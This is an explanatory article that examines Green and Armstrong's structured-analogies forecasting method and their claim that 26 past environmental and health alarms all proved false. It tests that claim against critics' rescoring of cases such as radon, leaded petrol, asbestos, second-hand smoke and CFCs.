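# Green and Armstrong's structured-analogies forecast of the global warming alarm

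## The structured-analogies method and how it was tested

Structured analogies is a forecasting method in which people list past situations similar to the one in question, and a fixed rule turns the outcomes of those situations into a forecast. Kesten Green, then a researcher at Monash University in Australia, and J. Scott Armstrong, of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, developed it in the early 2000s. In 2010 and 2011 they applied it to concern about man-made global warming, comparing it with 26 earlier environmental and health alarms. They defined an alarm as a forecast of human catastrophe that scientists, politicians and the media endorse and that comes with calls for strong action. The term does not imply that the forecast is false. They reported that none of the earlier forecasts had been accurate, and predicted that the global warming alarm too would fade after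 causing harmful policies.

Armstrong had studied for decades which forecasting methods do well and when. His 2001 handbook, *Principles of Forecasting*, drew on 40 specialists and 123 reviewers and summarized the research as rules called forecasting principles, which numbered 140 by 2007. Green and Armstrong (2007) write in *Global Warming* that 31 of the 140 have strong empirical support, while others have weaker support or rest on common sense. A recurring claim in this work is that experts who use unaided judgment, forecasting without any structured procedure, do badly on complex and uncertain questions, however much they know.

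### How the method works

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), the working paper that set out the method, Green and Armstrong suspected that people who use analogies without a structured method stop looking once they find one that suits the forecast they already favour. They retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was designing a course for Israeli high schools. The members guessed that their proposal would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced of them to think of comparable projects. He recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years, which he had already known when he made his first guess. The project took eight years.

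The procedure is meant to draw out such knowledge before a forecast is made. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target situation, the new case whose outcome is to be forecast, and if possible lists its potential outcomes. The administrator then recruits experts, preferably five or more, who are likely to know of similar cases. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how closely they match the target. The expert then notes the similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the outcome on the administrator's list that best matches how the analogy ended. Last, the administrator derives a forecast by a rule chosen in advance. Green and Armstrong did not leave this step to the experts because they thought them knowledgeable but unreliable at weighing complex information.

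Suppose a city's bus drivers threaten to strike, and the administrator lists three outcomes: a settlement with no strike, a short strike of under a week, or a longer one. An expert recalls three disputes and rates each for similarity. A rail dispute, rated 8, ended in a short strike. A teachers' dispute, rated 5, and a dock dispute, rated 4, both ended in a settlement. Green and Armstrong's own test used the outcome of the most similar analogy, which here gives a forecast of a short strike. Counting analogies instead gives a settlement, by two to one, and so does adding up the ratings, by nine to eight. Because the forecast can depend on the rule, an administrator who chooses the rule after seeing the analogies can also choose the forecast.

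### The test on eight conflicts

For the test, Green and Armstrong wrote up eight real conflicts in two pages or less, disguised them where they thought it necessary, and gave each between three and six possible outcomes. They recruited experts by emailing ten public mailing lists, the lists of two organisations, a university politics department and 15 individual experts, and mostly trusted people to judge their own expertise. They discarded eight responses because the expert had recognised the conflict. Five people who knew what had really happened rated the possible outcomes, and a forecast counted as correct if it matched the one with the highest median rating.

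| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment, % correct (forecasts) | Structured analogies, % correct (forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telecoms company | 25 | 0 (8) | 8 (12) |
| Artists occupy a gallery | 17 | 10 (20) | 27 (11) |
| Sports players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 18 (11) | 57 (14) |
| Employee disputes the downgrading of her job | 25 | 31 (13) | 36 (14) |
| Manufacturer weighs new plants | 33 | 36 (14) | 38 (8) |
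| Appliance maker courts a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 (17) | 50 (12) |
| Two nations dispute a dam | 33 | 50 (8) | 92 (12) |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 (15) | 57 (14) |
| Average across conflicts | 28 | 32 (106) | 46 (97) |

Unaided judgment was right 32% of the time, barely above the 28% expected from random guessing. Structured analogies were right 46% of the time and did better on seven of the eight conflicts. The journal version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), gives the same main figures. If the two methods were equally good, a lead this large would occur about 4% of the time.

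Most of that lead comes from two conflicts, the players' pay demand and the dam. Across the other six, structured analogies averaged 36% and unaided judgment 31%.

The dam result has a further problem. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, which they considered unnecessary because they wanted expertise rather than a representative sample. Of the 106 "unaided" forecasts, 44 came from people whom they had asked for analogies and who could think of none, including all eight unaided forecasts on the dam. The 92% against 50% there therefore compares people who knew of similar cases with people who did not, and the first group may have known more about the subject. Green and Armstrong's defence was that the 44 forecasts were, if anything, slightly more accurate than the other unaided ones, so pooling them favoured unaided judgment. That is a fair point, but counting everyone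 they asked to use the method, whether or not they managed it, lowers its success rate from 46% to roughly 42%. The method is still more accurate than unaided judgment, but by a smaller margin.

The highest accuracy in the study was 60%, for experts who had two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one. That figure rests on only 23 forecasts, and Green and Armstrong arrived at it after sorting their experts in several ways, so it is a better guide to whom to recruit than to how accurate their forecasts will be. Experts with five or more years as conflict specialists did slightly worse than those with fewer. This fits a companion study, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), in which Green and Armstrong compared 106 forecasts by unaided experts with 169 by novices and found the experts' forecasts little more accurate.

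The fixed rule seems to have been worth using. After listing their analogies, the experts also made their own predictions, which were right 42% of the time. In 22 cases an expert's prediction contradicted his or her own analogies. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, whereas the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Four other rules, which used all 210 rated analogies instead of just each expert's closest one, were right only 39 or 40% of the time. Collaboration did not help. Experts who discussed the problem with others were right in 42% of forecasts, compared with 44% for those who worked alone, and they took longer.

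In all eight problems, a few identifiable parties had to choose from a short list of possible decisions, and an observer could later say which one they chose. The test is decent evidence that analogies beat unaided judgment on problems like these. It is much weaker evidence about quantities driven by physical processes, such as temperature, and no evidence about how to tell whether an old warning was true. Outside experts who did not know how the target had turned out supplied the analogies, and Green and Armstrong settled the rule before they tested its accuracy. The 46% figure does not carry over to a study that lacks either safeguard. Green and Armstrong noted that they had only eight situations, but they expected the method to be useful elsewhere, especially where a situation is complex and several analogies exist.

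### Later tests

Other researchers applied the method to government policy, as Savio and Nikolopoulos had proposed in *A strategic forecasting framework for governmental decision making* (2013). In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) had 55 experts forecast the results of two schemes in an EU country, one that subsidised laptops for students and one that trained parents in internet safety. The experts answered five questions, such as what share of eligible students would buy a laptop. Twenty experts used unaided judgment, and twenty used what the researchers called semi-structured analogies, in which experts list and rate analogies but then make the forecast themselves, without the fixed rule that had helped in the original test.

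Analogies cut the average percentage error from 95% to 87%, a relative improvement of 8.4%. They did worse than unaided judgment on two of the five questions, and without the question about how many weeks the laptop scheme would take to reach half of the students, the analogies group has the larger average error. Group methods did far better. The Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds and see a summary of the answers after each round, improved on unaided judgment by 27%. Five experts who pooled their analogies over dinner improved on it by 54.4%, which is hard to reconcile with Green and Armstrong's finding on collaboration. But that was one group, all of its members were highly expert, and Nikolopoulos and colleagues ran no significance tests.

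A second test had a similar result but provides even weaker evidence. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission. Two of the three questions were so easy that everyone got them right. On the third, which had five options, 22.6% were right unaided and 27.3% were right using semi-structured analogies, about a dozen correct answers in each case. The same students did the unaided task first and the analogies task two days later, so practice could account for a difference that small. Groups that discussed their analogies were right 57.1% of the time.

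Litsiou and colleagues also cite a 2018 review in which Armstrong and Green reported that structured analogies reduced error by an average of 40% across ten comparisons from three studies. The reduction in the original test was 21%. The direction of these results is fairly consistent, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and none of the tests described here involved a forecast about nature or one that ran for decades.

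### How the authors came to climate

Green and Armstrong's first work on climate used the forecasting principles, not analogies. It assessed the forecasting methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. Green and Armstrong wrote to 240 experts to ask where to find the most credible long-term temperature forecasts, and most of those who named a source named the IPCC's 2007 report. They then each read chapter 8, on climate models, and scored its methods against their checklist of principles, from −2 (fails to comply with the principle) to +2 (consistent with it). They judged 127 of the 140 principles relevant and had enough information to rate 89. By their count, the IPCC had violated 72 of those 89 (81%), 60 clearly and 12 "apparently".

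The alleged violations included relying on complex models where uncertainty is high, offering no evidence that the models were accurate on data held back from them, and not being conservative. Green and Armstrong concluded that a no-change forecast, which assumes temperature will stay at its present level, would be more accurate than the IPCC's. They added that this did not mean they expected the climate to stay the same, only that nobody yet knew enough to make useful long-term forecasts of it.

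The 81% figure is less reliable than it looks because it tallies the judgments of two raters who had both helped develop the checklist and who discussed their disagreements before settling the scores. They had asked others to repeat the audit, but nobody had done so by the time of publication. The figure also measures procedure rather than accuracy, since a forecaster can break many rules of good practice and still be right.

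The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2007) replied with a mock audit, *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*, on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. He wrote that Green and Armstrong appeared to have read one chapter of the report and none of the primary literature, and to have spoken to none of the roughly 20 groups that build climate models. He thought this explained their mistake about testing. Modellers do test their models on conditions they were not tuned for, such as the last ice age, and they had forecast the effects of the Pinatubo volcanic eruption. In the discussion under the post, Schmidt added that the basic confusion, in his view, was between climate models and statistical models, which are curves fitted to past data. Climate modellers change their models when they learn something about a physical process from field campaigns or satellites, not to improve the match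 with past temperatures. He also agreed with a reader who went through about ten of the ratings and found them too harsh. In one, Green and Armstrong had marked the chapter down for lacking a cost-benefit analysis, which is the job of a different IPCC working group.

The article published later that year shows that the charge that Green and Armstrong consulted nobody on the other side goes too far. IPCC authors and reviewers made up 70% of the 240 experts they had written to. They had also openly invited other researchers to do their own ratings, and they thank Kevin Trenberth, a lead author of the IPCC report, for suggestions on a draft. But their questionnaire asked where to find credible forecasts, not how the models work or how modellers test them, which is where Schmidt said they had gone wrong. They had a better case on the narrower point that chapter 8 itself did not report how accurate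 the models' long-range forecasts had been, since Schmidt's examples came from work outside it.

One of the 12 apparent violations was a failure to obtain information from analogous cases. Green and Armstrong had a method for obtaining it, called structured analogies, and three years later they searched for analogous cases themselves.

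## How Green and Armstrong chose 26 past alarms and what they predicted

Green and Armstrong looked for past alarms rather than past changes in climate, because they wanted to forecast the course of the present alarm. Armstrong explained this reasoning in March 2011 in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives' science committee. In the written testimony, *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) accused climate forecasters of breaking the principles of objectivity and full disclosure. They concluded that the warming alarm was a political movement, citing opinion polls and the forecasters' lack of interest in forecasting research. They then used structured analogies to forecast how that movement would turn out. Their separate forecast for temperature was no change.

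The target situation was therefore social: whether the alarm would last, whether governments would act on it, and whether their actions would help. Earlier alarms could plausibly help predict these outcomes, since they depend on how politicians, journalists and voters behave. But Green and Armstrong also recorded whether each earlier forecast had come true, and used the results to call the warming alarm the latest in a line of false ones. That is a claim about nature, and whether carbon dioxide warms the planet does not depend on how people campaign about it.

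### The search and the list

The statistician Andrew Gelman quoted the procedure from the manuscript in a 2013 blog post, *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*. Green and Armstrong would search the literature and ask experts with different viewpoints for analogies, screen the proposals, code the ones that passed, and derive a forecast using a mechanical rule they had fixed in advance.

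Green and Armstrong began their question to the experts with the IPCC's warning that temperatures would rise and cause serious harm unless carbon dioxide emissions fell substantially. They then asked for other cases of "widespread alarm over predictions of serious harm" that people could avert only at considerable cost. They were particularly interested in alarms that experts had endorsed and authorities had taken seriously. They did not ask for alarms that had proved false. Armstrong and colleagues add that they deliberately contacted researchers who believed in the warming alarm and posted appeals on email lists and websites. That was a sensible precaution, but the testimony does not show how many experts replied or who proposed which alarms.

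The search produced 71 proposals. To stay on the list, a case had to have a known outcome and meet three criteria:

- The alarm rested on forecasts of human catastrophe arising from the effects of human activity on the physical environment.
- Scientists, politicians and the media endorsed it.
- Calls for strong action accompanied it.

Twenty-six cases passed. The dates below are Green and Armstrong's, but the grouping by subject is not.

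| Subject | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Population and resources | Population growth and famine, Malthus (1798); timber famine (1865); uncontrolled reproduction and degeneration, the fear behind eugenics (1883); soil erosion (1934); population growth and famine, Ehrlich (1968); population growth and famine, Meadows (1972) |
| Atmosphere | Global cooling (1970); supersonic airliners and the ozone layer (1970); acid rain (1974); CFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, and the ozone hole (1985) |
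| Chemicals | Lead in petrol (1928); asbestos (1939); fluoride in drinking water (1945); DDT and cancer (1962); environmental tobacco smoke (1971); organophosphate pesticides (1976); environmental toxins and breast cancer (1990); mercury in childhood inoculations and autism (2005) |
| Food | Listeria in cheese (1985); salmonella in eggs (1988); mad cow disease (1996); dioxin in Belgian poultry (1999); mercury in fish (2004) |
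| Radiation and electromagnetic fields | Electrical wiring and cancer (1979); radon in homes (1985); cell phone towers and cancer (2008) |

Seventeen of the 26 alarms date from 1970 or later. In a later book chapter, *Forecasting global climate change*, Green and Armstrong (2014) took the number of cases and their recent frequency as a sign that such alarms are a common social phenomenon. But the cases are not all independent. Three are versions of the same forecast about population and famine, two concern the ozone layer, and two concern electromagnetic fields. Merging each group into one case leaves 22.

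### Coding and results

Green and Armstrong did the coding themselves, each working independently. The testimony has six questions:

| Question | Scale |
|---|---|
| What forecasting method lay behind the alarm? | Type of method |
| Did the proposed action involve substantive government intervention? | Yes or no |
| How accurate was the forecast? | −1 wrong direction; 0 no or minor effect; +1 accurate |
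| Did substantive government intervention take place? | Yes or no |
| What was the net benefit of government policies to date? | −1 to +1 |
| Have the policies persisted? | 0 reversed; 1 little or no change; 2 strengthened |

The policy scale varied between versions. In the version Gelman examined, it had four categories: harmful, ineffective, uncertain and effective. Nick Cox, a commenter on Gelman's post, pointed out that only one of the four was favourable.

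By Green and Armstrong's count, none of the 26 forecasts was accurate. Twenty-five of the alarms came with calls for government intervention, and governments intervened in 23 cases. None of those 23 interventions was effective, and 20 did harm.

The finding about policy depends heavily on the finding about accuracy. If a feared harm was never going to happen, no policy could have prevented it, so a coder who marks the forecast as wrong almost has to conclude that the policy did no good. None of the six questions covers what would have happened if nobody had acted, so the coding cannot distinguish a false alarm from a real danger that people dealt with in time.

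Green and Armstrong also reported that none of the alarms was based on scientific forecasting procedures, and thought this explained why the forecasts had failed. But all except three of the alarms began before Armstrong's handbook of forecasting principles came out in 2001. Hardly any warning in history would meet that standard, including the ones that came true, so failing to meet it is weak evidence that an alarm is false.

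### The DDT case

Armstrong and colleagues used the insecticide DDT to show Congress what a case looked like. The alarm began in 1962 with Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring*, which they summarised as claiming that DDT was a dangerous cause of cancer. They described her forecasting method as a speculative scenario, with no direct evidence of harm to people. The proposed actions were bans on DDT exports and on World Bank loans to countries that used it. The endorsers they named included Senator Al Gore, a commission appointed by President Carter, and scientists at institutions such as Stanford.

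For the outcome, they wrote that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned DDT in 1972 after an 80-day hearing, and that Europe and Africa followed under pressure from international agencies. They added that nobody had found any actual harm to humans, while millions had died of malaria and other mosquito-borne diseases. The description does not include the scores, but since no forecast earned a +1, DDT must have scored 0 or −1 for accuracy. Judging by the text, they almost certainly counted the ban among the 20 harmful interventions.

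The claim about cancer is now too strong. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans, based on sufficient evidence in animals and limited evidence in people. "No harm found" is therefore a poor summary of the evidence, although the classification does not confirm a forecast of widespread cancer, and a score of 0 is still defensible.

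The claim about malaria has bigger problems. The EPA's order ended most uses of DDT on American crops but did not stop public health uses or exports. The Stockholm Convention, the 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, still lets countries spray DDT against mosquitoes that carry disease. Donors did discourage its use in some places, which may well have led to deaths, but mosquitoes were also becoming resistant to it. In 2014, Green and Armstrong attributed millions of deaths to the ban without showing how many people DDT would have saved or that the ban was what kept it from them.

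The description also leaves out birds. Carson warned about wildlife as well as people, and her warning about wildlife held up best. Biologists traced thinning eggshells in eagles and falcons to a breakdown product of DDT, and the birds recovered after the restrictions. Green and Armstrong titled the analogy "DDT and cancer" and never scored the wildlife forecast. The choice of politicians is also odd, because Carter became president in 1977 and Gore entered the Senate in 1985, long after the ban. Green and Armstrong cite only two sources, a 2004 article that calls the case against DDT "scientific fraud" and a 1994 chapter on DDT's "myths and facts".

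### How the procedure differed from the tested one

The 2007 test used outside experts and disguised the conflicts where necessary. In the warming study, everyone knew the target, which was one of the most divisive issues in politics. Green and Armstrong searched for cases alongside the experts, decided which proposals qualified, and scored them. By then they had published an audit condemning the IPCC's methods, and Armstrong had publicly challenged Gore to a $10,000 bet that temperatures would not rise as forecast. Researchers with that much at stake can still code fairly, but the 2007 test did not depend on their doing so, and its 46% success rate therefore does not apply to this study.

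Green and Armstrong also dropped the similarity ratings. They counted all 26 cases equally instead of relying on the closest analogies, so listeria in cheese has the same weight as the ozone hole. Gelman objected to this kind of comparison, arguing that power lines and radon could threaten only a limited number of people, whereas the alarm over warming includes flooded cities and countries. He was open to learning about large risks from small ones as long as the extrapolation was a formal part of the model, but Green and Armstrong's model did not include it.

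### Could a well-founded warning get onto the list?

The screening removed 45 of the 71 proposals. Neither the testimony nor the 2014 chapter names them or explains which criterion each one failed. Cases could have been dropped for legitimate reasons, such as an outcome that is still unknown or a danger that humans did not cause. But 45 cases are enough to change the result. If a third of them were accurate warnings, 15 of the 71 proposals were accurate, or about one in five.

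Green and Armstrong wrote in 2010 that their findings seemed insensitive to which analogies they included. If no forecast on their list is accurate, removing cases cannot change that result, but adding cases could.

The criteria also tend to exclude some sound warnings. An alarm needed politicians' support, which rules out cases where governments ignored a warning until the damage was done. In the 1980s, for example, some scientists and inshore fishermen warned that Canada was overestimating its northern cod stocks. The government kept quotas high, and the fishery collapsed in 1992. A danger that is cheap to remove is also unlikely to qualify, since the experts were asked about harm that was costly to avert.

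Green and Armstrong screened other cases more loosely. Salmonella in eggs and a preservative in vaccines are hardly effects of human activity on the physical environment. The list also includes cell phone towers, dated 2008, although the screening required a known outcome and cancers can take decades to appear. If those cases qualify, smoking seems to qualify too. Scientists, health officials and newspapers endorsed the warnings about it in the 1960s, and calls for strong action followed. Green and Armstrong accept that long-term smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease, but they left it out and included environmental tobacco smoke, where they think the forecasts failed.

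Green and Armstrong do the same with lead, asbestos, radon and organophosphates. They mention harm to heavily exposed workers, but define the alarm as the claim that the general public was also in danger. The earlier warnings about workers were correct, yet they appear only as background to later warnings that Green and Armstrong scored as wrong. This is my biggest doubt about the list, because leaving out accurate warnings would bias the result even if every score were fair.

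### Four versions, one list

The earliest public trace of the study is an abstract and list of cases in The Hockey Schtick's *Paper* (2010), a September 2010 post on a blog critical of climate science. The abstract already reports that 26 of 71 proposed alarms were kept, and the list is identical to the later ones. Its criteria required an alarm to warn of future disasters but did not mention human activity or the physical environment. The abstract of the unpublished manuscript, Green's *The Global Warming Alarm* (2011), includes that requirement and gives the same numbers. Either Green and Armstrong had applied it from the start or it excluded no further alarms.

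The congressional testimony followed in March 2011. *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011), a draft from two days before the hearing, has the same totals as the corrected text of 3 April. Armstrong and colleagues called the findings preliminary and expected them to change as they added cases and had other people, especially experts in each field, do their own coding. Short descriptions were available for only nine of the 26 cases. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless end the corrected abstract by recommending that the government stop funding climate research and repeal regulations based on global warming, although they also based this on the audit and the temperature tests.

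By the time of the 2014 chapter, Green and Armstrong had written short descriptions of all 26 cases. The list and the totals had not changed, and they were still inviting others to submit ratings. In 2010 and 2011 they had used the analogies to forecast what would happen to the warming alarm, but in 2014 they used them to ask whether the alarm was unusual, and concluded that it was not.

### Has the alarm faded?

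The 2010 abstract predicts that the alarm "will fade, but not before much additional harm" from decisions based on unscientific forecasts. The abstract of the 2011 manuscript keeps only the prediction of harm. In the 2014 chapter, Green and Armstrong wrote that past alarms typically faded slowly from public attention, while harmful policies often remained.

Sixteen years later, the alarm has not faded among scientists or in the news. In December 2026, the Associated Press reported in *'Crazy' November record heat hit levels not expected until the 2030s* that November's global temperature had reached a level many climate models had not projected for another seven or eight years. Scientists called the readings "horrifying" and "insane". News coverage during a record month is only a rough guide to public concern, and that concern could still decline. Because Green and Armstrong set no date,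 continued alarm cannot strictly prove them wrong, which makes their prediction less useful.

Policy has also only partly matched the forecast. Green and Armstrong expected policies to outlast the alarm, but in the United States policies are being reversed while the alarm continues. President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in January 2025, and that July Congress cut short tax credits for wind power, solar power and electric cars. The European Union fits the forecast better, since it has kept its legal target of net-zero emissions by 2050. Whether such policies do more harm than good depends largely on how much damage warming would otherwise cause, which cannot be determined from the analogies.

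### The separate forecast about temperature

The 2014 chapter also contains a forecast that is much easier to check. Green and Armstrong predicted that global average temperature in each year to 2113 would stay within 0.5°C of the 2013 average. This forecast came from their no-change model, not from the 26 analogies. They had tested that model against a forecast of 0.03°C of warming a year, a rate they took from the IPCC. For forecasts 11 to 100 years ahead over the years 1851 to 1975, the errors of the warming forecasts were about eight times as large as those of the no-change model.

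That test put the warming forecast at a disadvantage. Green and Armstrong took a warming rate that the IPCC had projected for a future with much higher emissions and applied it to the nineteenth century. They also ended the test in 1975, just before the recent warming began. On satellite data from 2008 to 2014, the warming forecast's errors were only 27% larger than the no-change model's.

Green and Armstrong chose to measure their forecast against the satellite series from the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH), which estimates the temperature of the lower atmosphere. They considered it less likely to be biased than the surface record. Roy Spencer, one of the scientists who produce the series, reported in *2024 Sets New Record for Warmest Year In Satellite Era (Since 1979)* (2025) that 2024 was 0.77°C above the 1991–2020 average. Because 2013 was close to that average, 2024 was outside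 the predicted range by roughly a quarter of a degree.

In the monthly figures in Spencer's *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026* (2026), 2025 was about 0.47°C above the same average, near the top of the range, and the first five months of 2026 were between 0.35°C and 0.53°C above it. The figure then rose to 0.61°C in September and 0.69°C in October, according to Watts Up With That?'s *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for October, 2026* (2026). Part of this warmth is temporary. In *October 2026 Temperature Update*, Rohde (2026) reported a record-strength El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperatures, and expected 2026 to be the warmest year on record at the surface.

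The long-term trend is a better test than any single year. Spencer estimates it at 0.16°C per decade since 1979, about half the rate that Green and Armstrong attributed to the IPCC and well above their own forecast of zero. If warming continues at that rate, the trend line will be half a degree above its 2013 level by the mid-2040s, almost 70 years before their forecast ends.

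## How critics checked the 26 cases

The result spread mainly through opinion articles and climate-sceptic blogs. Green wrote in *Warnings too vivid to be true* (2011), a column for an Iowa newspaper, that all 26 alarms were false, either completely or because the remedies did much more harm than the problem. *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming*, a PJ Media opinion article from August 2011, makes the same claim, and a September 2010 post on a climate-sceptic blog had already presented the cases as 26 "false alarms". Green's wording is looser than the study's, because an accurate forecast can count as a false alarm if the remedy was harmful enough.

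No peer-reviewed assessment of the 26 cases seems to exist. The full manuscript stayed unpublished, and the congressional testimony, which appeared in the journal *Energy & Environment*, contains only totals, not the score for each case. *Baseless panics and consensus opinions* (2013), a sympathetic blog post, sorted 24 of the cases without any research and counted 14 as baseless or overblown, six as unclear and four as really significant. One person's quick sort is weak evidence, but Green and Armstrong had counted none as really significant.

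### Gelman's review

Gelman made the most careful check. He liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". He looked at the two cases he knew something about: electrical wiring and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. He had worked on radon with Phil Price in the 1990s. He doubted that such limited risks were comparable with global warming, and he disputed many of the scores.

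Green and Armstrong scored the forecasts about electrical wiring and radon −1 for accuracy, or "wrong direction". Taken literally, this means that wiring prevents cancer and that radon at home saves lives. Gelman knew that some people believe this about radon, but considered it a minority view. The scores also don't fit Green and Armstrong's 2014 chapter, where they wrote that thousands of studies had failed to link wiring to any health effect, and that the effect of radon in homes was small or non-existent. Both descriptions call for a 0. Correcting the scores would not change the headline result, since a 0 also counts as inaccurate. But such a basic error in both of the cases Gelman could check casts doubt on the other 24.

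A commenter called Phil, apparently Price, then rescored radon item by item:

| Question | Green and Armstrong | Phil | Phil's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting method | 2 | 2 | Forecasters extrapolated a genuine effect to low doses; 3 or 4 is also arguable |
| Accuracy of forecast | −1 (wrong direction) | +1 (accurate) | The best studies find more lung cancer at around the level where the government recommends action; 0 is also arguable |
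| Did the proposal involve substantive intervention? | 1 (yes) | 1 (yes) | Depends on what "substantive" means |
| Did substantive intervention take place? | 1 (yes) | 1 (yes) | Tests in military housing and many schools, plus information campaigns |
| Effect of policy | 1 (harmful) | 3 (uncertain) | Testing and repairs have surely saved lives, but perhaps not enough to justify the cost; 4 (effective) is also arguable |

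Phil changed only two scores, but Green and Armstrong's conclusions depend on those two. The last row also illustrates Nick Cox's objection that only one of the four policy categories was favourable. A policy that saved lives at a debatable cost can score no better than "uncertain".

Phil's +1 may be generous. According to Green and Armstrong, the EPA forecast up to 30,000 lung cancer deaths a year from radon. The agency's later estimate is about 21,000, while Gelman put the figure at several thousand. If Gelman is right, the danger was real but the EPA overestimated the deaths by a large factor. The scale has no score for that, so a coder has to choose between "accurate" and "no or minor effect". The second choice puts an exaggerated warning in the same category as a baseless one.

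### Lead in petrol

Leaded petrol is the clearest mistake on the list. Green and Armstrong described the danger to the wider community as speculation, and wrote that there was "no scientific evidence that lead from vehicle exhaust was harmful in practice".

There was plenty of evidence that lead in petrol raised lead levels in people's blood. The EPA had ordered lead out of American petrol from 1975 partly because exhaust was poisoning children. In *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022) found that blood lead fell in every country they examined as lead was removed from petrol. In the United States, average blood lead fell by more than 90% between 1976 and 1995, closely following the yearly cuts in petrol lead. The share of young children with at least 10 micrograms per decilitre fell from nearly 80% to under 5%. Bans on lead in paint and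 plumbing probably contributed, and in a few cities blood lead fell without a matching change in petrol. But a 1999 review of 17 studies, published 12 years before Armstrong testified, had found a median correlation of 0.94 between lead in petrol and lead in blood.

Lower blood lead does not by itself prove that exhaust fumes harmed anyone. Better evidence comes from American motor racing, which was exempt from the ban on leaded fuel and switched to unleaded only in 2007. Hollingsworth and Rudik (2021), in *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality*, found that leaded racing fuel had raised lead levels in air and blood and increased deaths among the elderly. Before the switch, elderly people died at almost the same rate in counties with race tracks as in other counties, according to the American Economic Association's *Removing lead from auto racing* (2021). Afterwards, the death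 rate in race-track counties fell clearly below that of the others. Neighbouring counties improved less, as expected if lead was the cause. *A Thousand Cuts* used the same switch to show that lead exposure lowered children's results in elementary school.

The racing studies came too late for Green and Armstrong to use, but research linking lead to lower intelligence in children goes back to the 1970s. The harm was also considerable, so the correct score is +1. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that childhood exposure to leaded petrol lowered the IQ of the living US population by a total of about 824 million points, or between two and three points per person.

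### Asbestos and second-hand smoke

The score for asbestos depends on which forecast the coder evaluates. Green and Armstrong accepted that asbestos harmed workers, but objected that others had extended this harm to the general population and predicted millions of excess deaths from tiny exposures.

The asbestos forecast was accurate if it meant that asbestos would kill workers. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos at work, which adds up to millions over a few decades. The forecast was also accurate for families and neighbours, though the numbers are much smaller. People who washed a worker's dusty clothes or lived near a mine developed mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos. Green and Armstrong's scepticism is reasonable if the forecast is about people who sit in a school or office with undamaged asbestos in the walls, because that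 risk is very small and hard to measure. But they dated this case 1939, when the warnings were about workers, decades before people worried about schools and offices. They seem to have taken the date from the warning about workers and the score from the later warning about buildings.

The case of second-hand smoke is less ambiguous. Green and Armstrong included it because, they said, lobbyists had extrapolated from smokers to bystanders and "proper epidemiological studies" had failed to find serious harm. Some large studies did find little harm. In the best known, Enstrom and Kabat reported in 2003 that they had found no significant link among Californians married to smokers. Critics replied that almost everyone breathed other people's smoke in the 1960s, when the study began, so the comparison group had also been exposed. In 2006 the US Surgeon General reviewed the evidence as a whole and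 concluded that living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30% and of heart disease by 25 to 30%.

Those increases are far smaller than the ones smokers face, and lung cancer is rare among non-smokers. But heart disease is common, so a modest increase in risk adds up to tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong describe the forecast as one of serious harm to bystanders, and that forecast was right, although a forecast that bystanders would be as badly off as smokers was wrong.

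### CFCs and harm that people averted

Green and Armstrong described the link between CFCs and ozone loss as speculative and poorly understood, and said the sea gives off 400 times as much chlorine as CFC production did at its peak. That comparison is misleading because sea salt dissolves in water, and rain washes nearly all of it out of the air before it reaches the ozone layer. CFCs don't dissolve or break down at low altitude, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1987, research aircraft over Antarctica measured ozone falling sharply where reactive chlorine rose. Scientists had discovered the ozone hole by measurement, so it was never a forecast.

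The forecast about skin cancer is harder to score. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs and later phased them out. The ozone hole stopped growing, the ozone layer is slowly recovering, and the worst predicted health effects never occurred. A coder who looks only at these outcomes would mark the forecast as wrong, but it described what would happen if CFC production continued, which nobody has observed. A simulation that NASA scientists published in 2009 suggests that, with continued production, about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. The warning about CFCs was therefore not a false alarm, which is a warning of harm that would not have occurred even if nobody had acted.

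Any failed forecaster could say that the warning prevented the harm, and so claim to be right whatever happened. That excuse is acceptable only with independent evidence that the danger was real. One useful check is to see what happened after people removed the supposed cause. Blood lead fell after people stopped adding lead to petrol, and the ozone layer stopped thinning after CFC production ended. But autism diagnoses kept rising after manufacturers took a mercury preservative out of childhood vaccines. Green and Armstrong made this good point about vaccines themselves, and they could have applied the same check to lead and CFCs.

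### Verdicts that hold up

They were right about vaccines. Large studies in several countries have found no link between childhood vaccination and autism.

They were also right about Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote in 1968 that "the battle to feed humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer. Better crop varieties and more fertiliser helped a great deal, but Ehrlich cannot claim to have averted the disaster, because he had written that it was too late for any emergency programme to prevent it.

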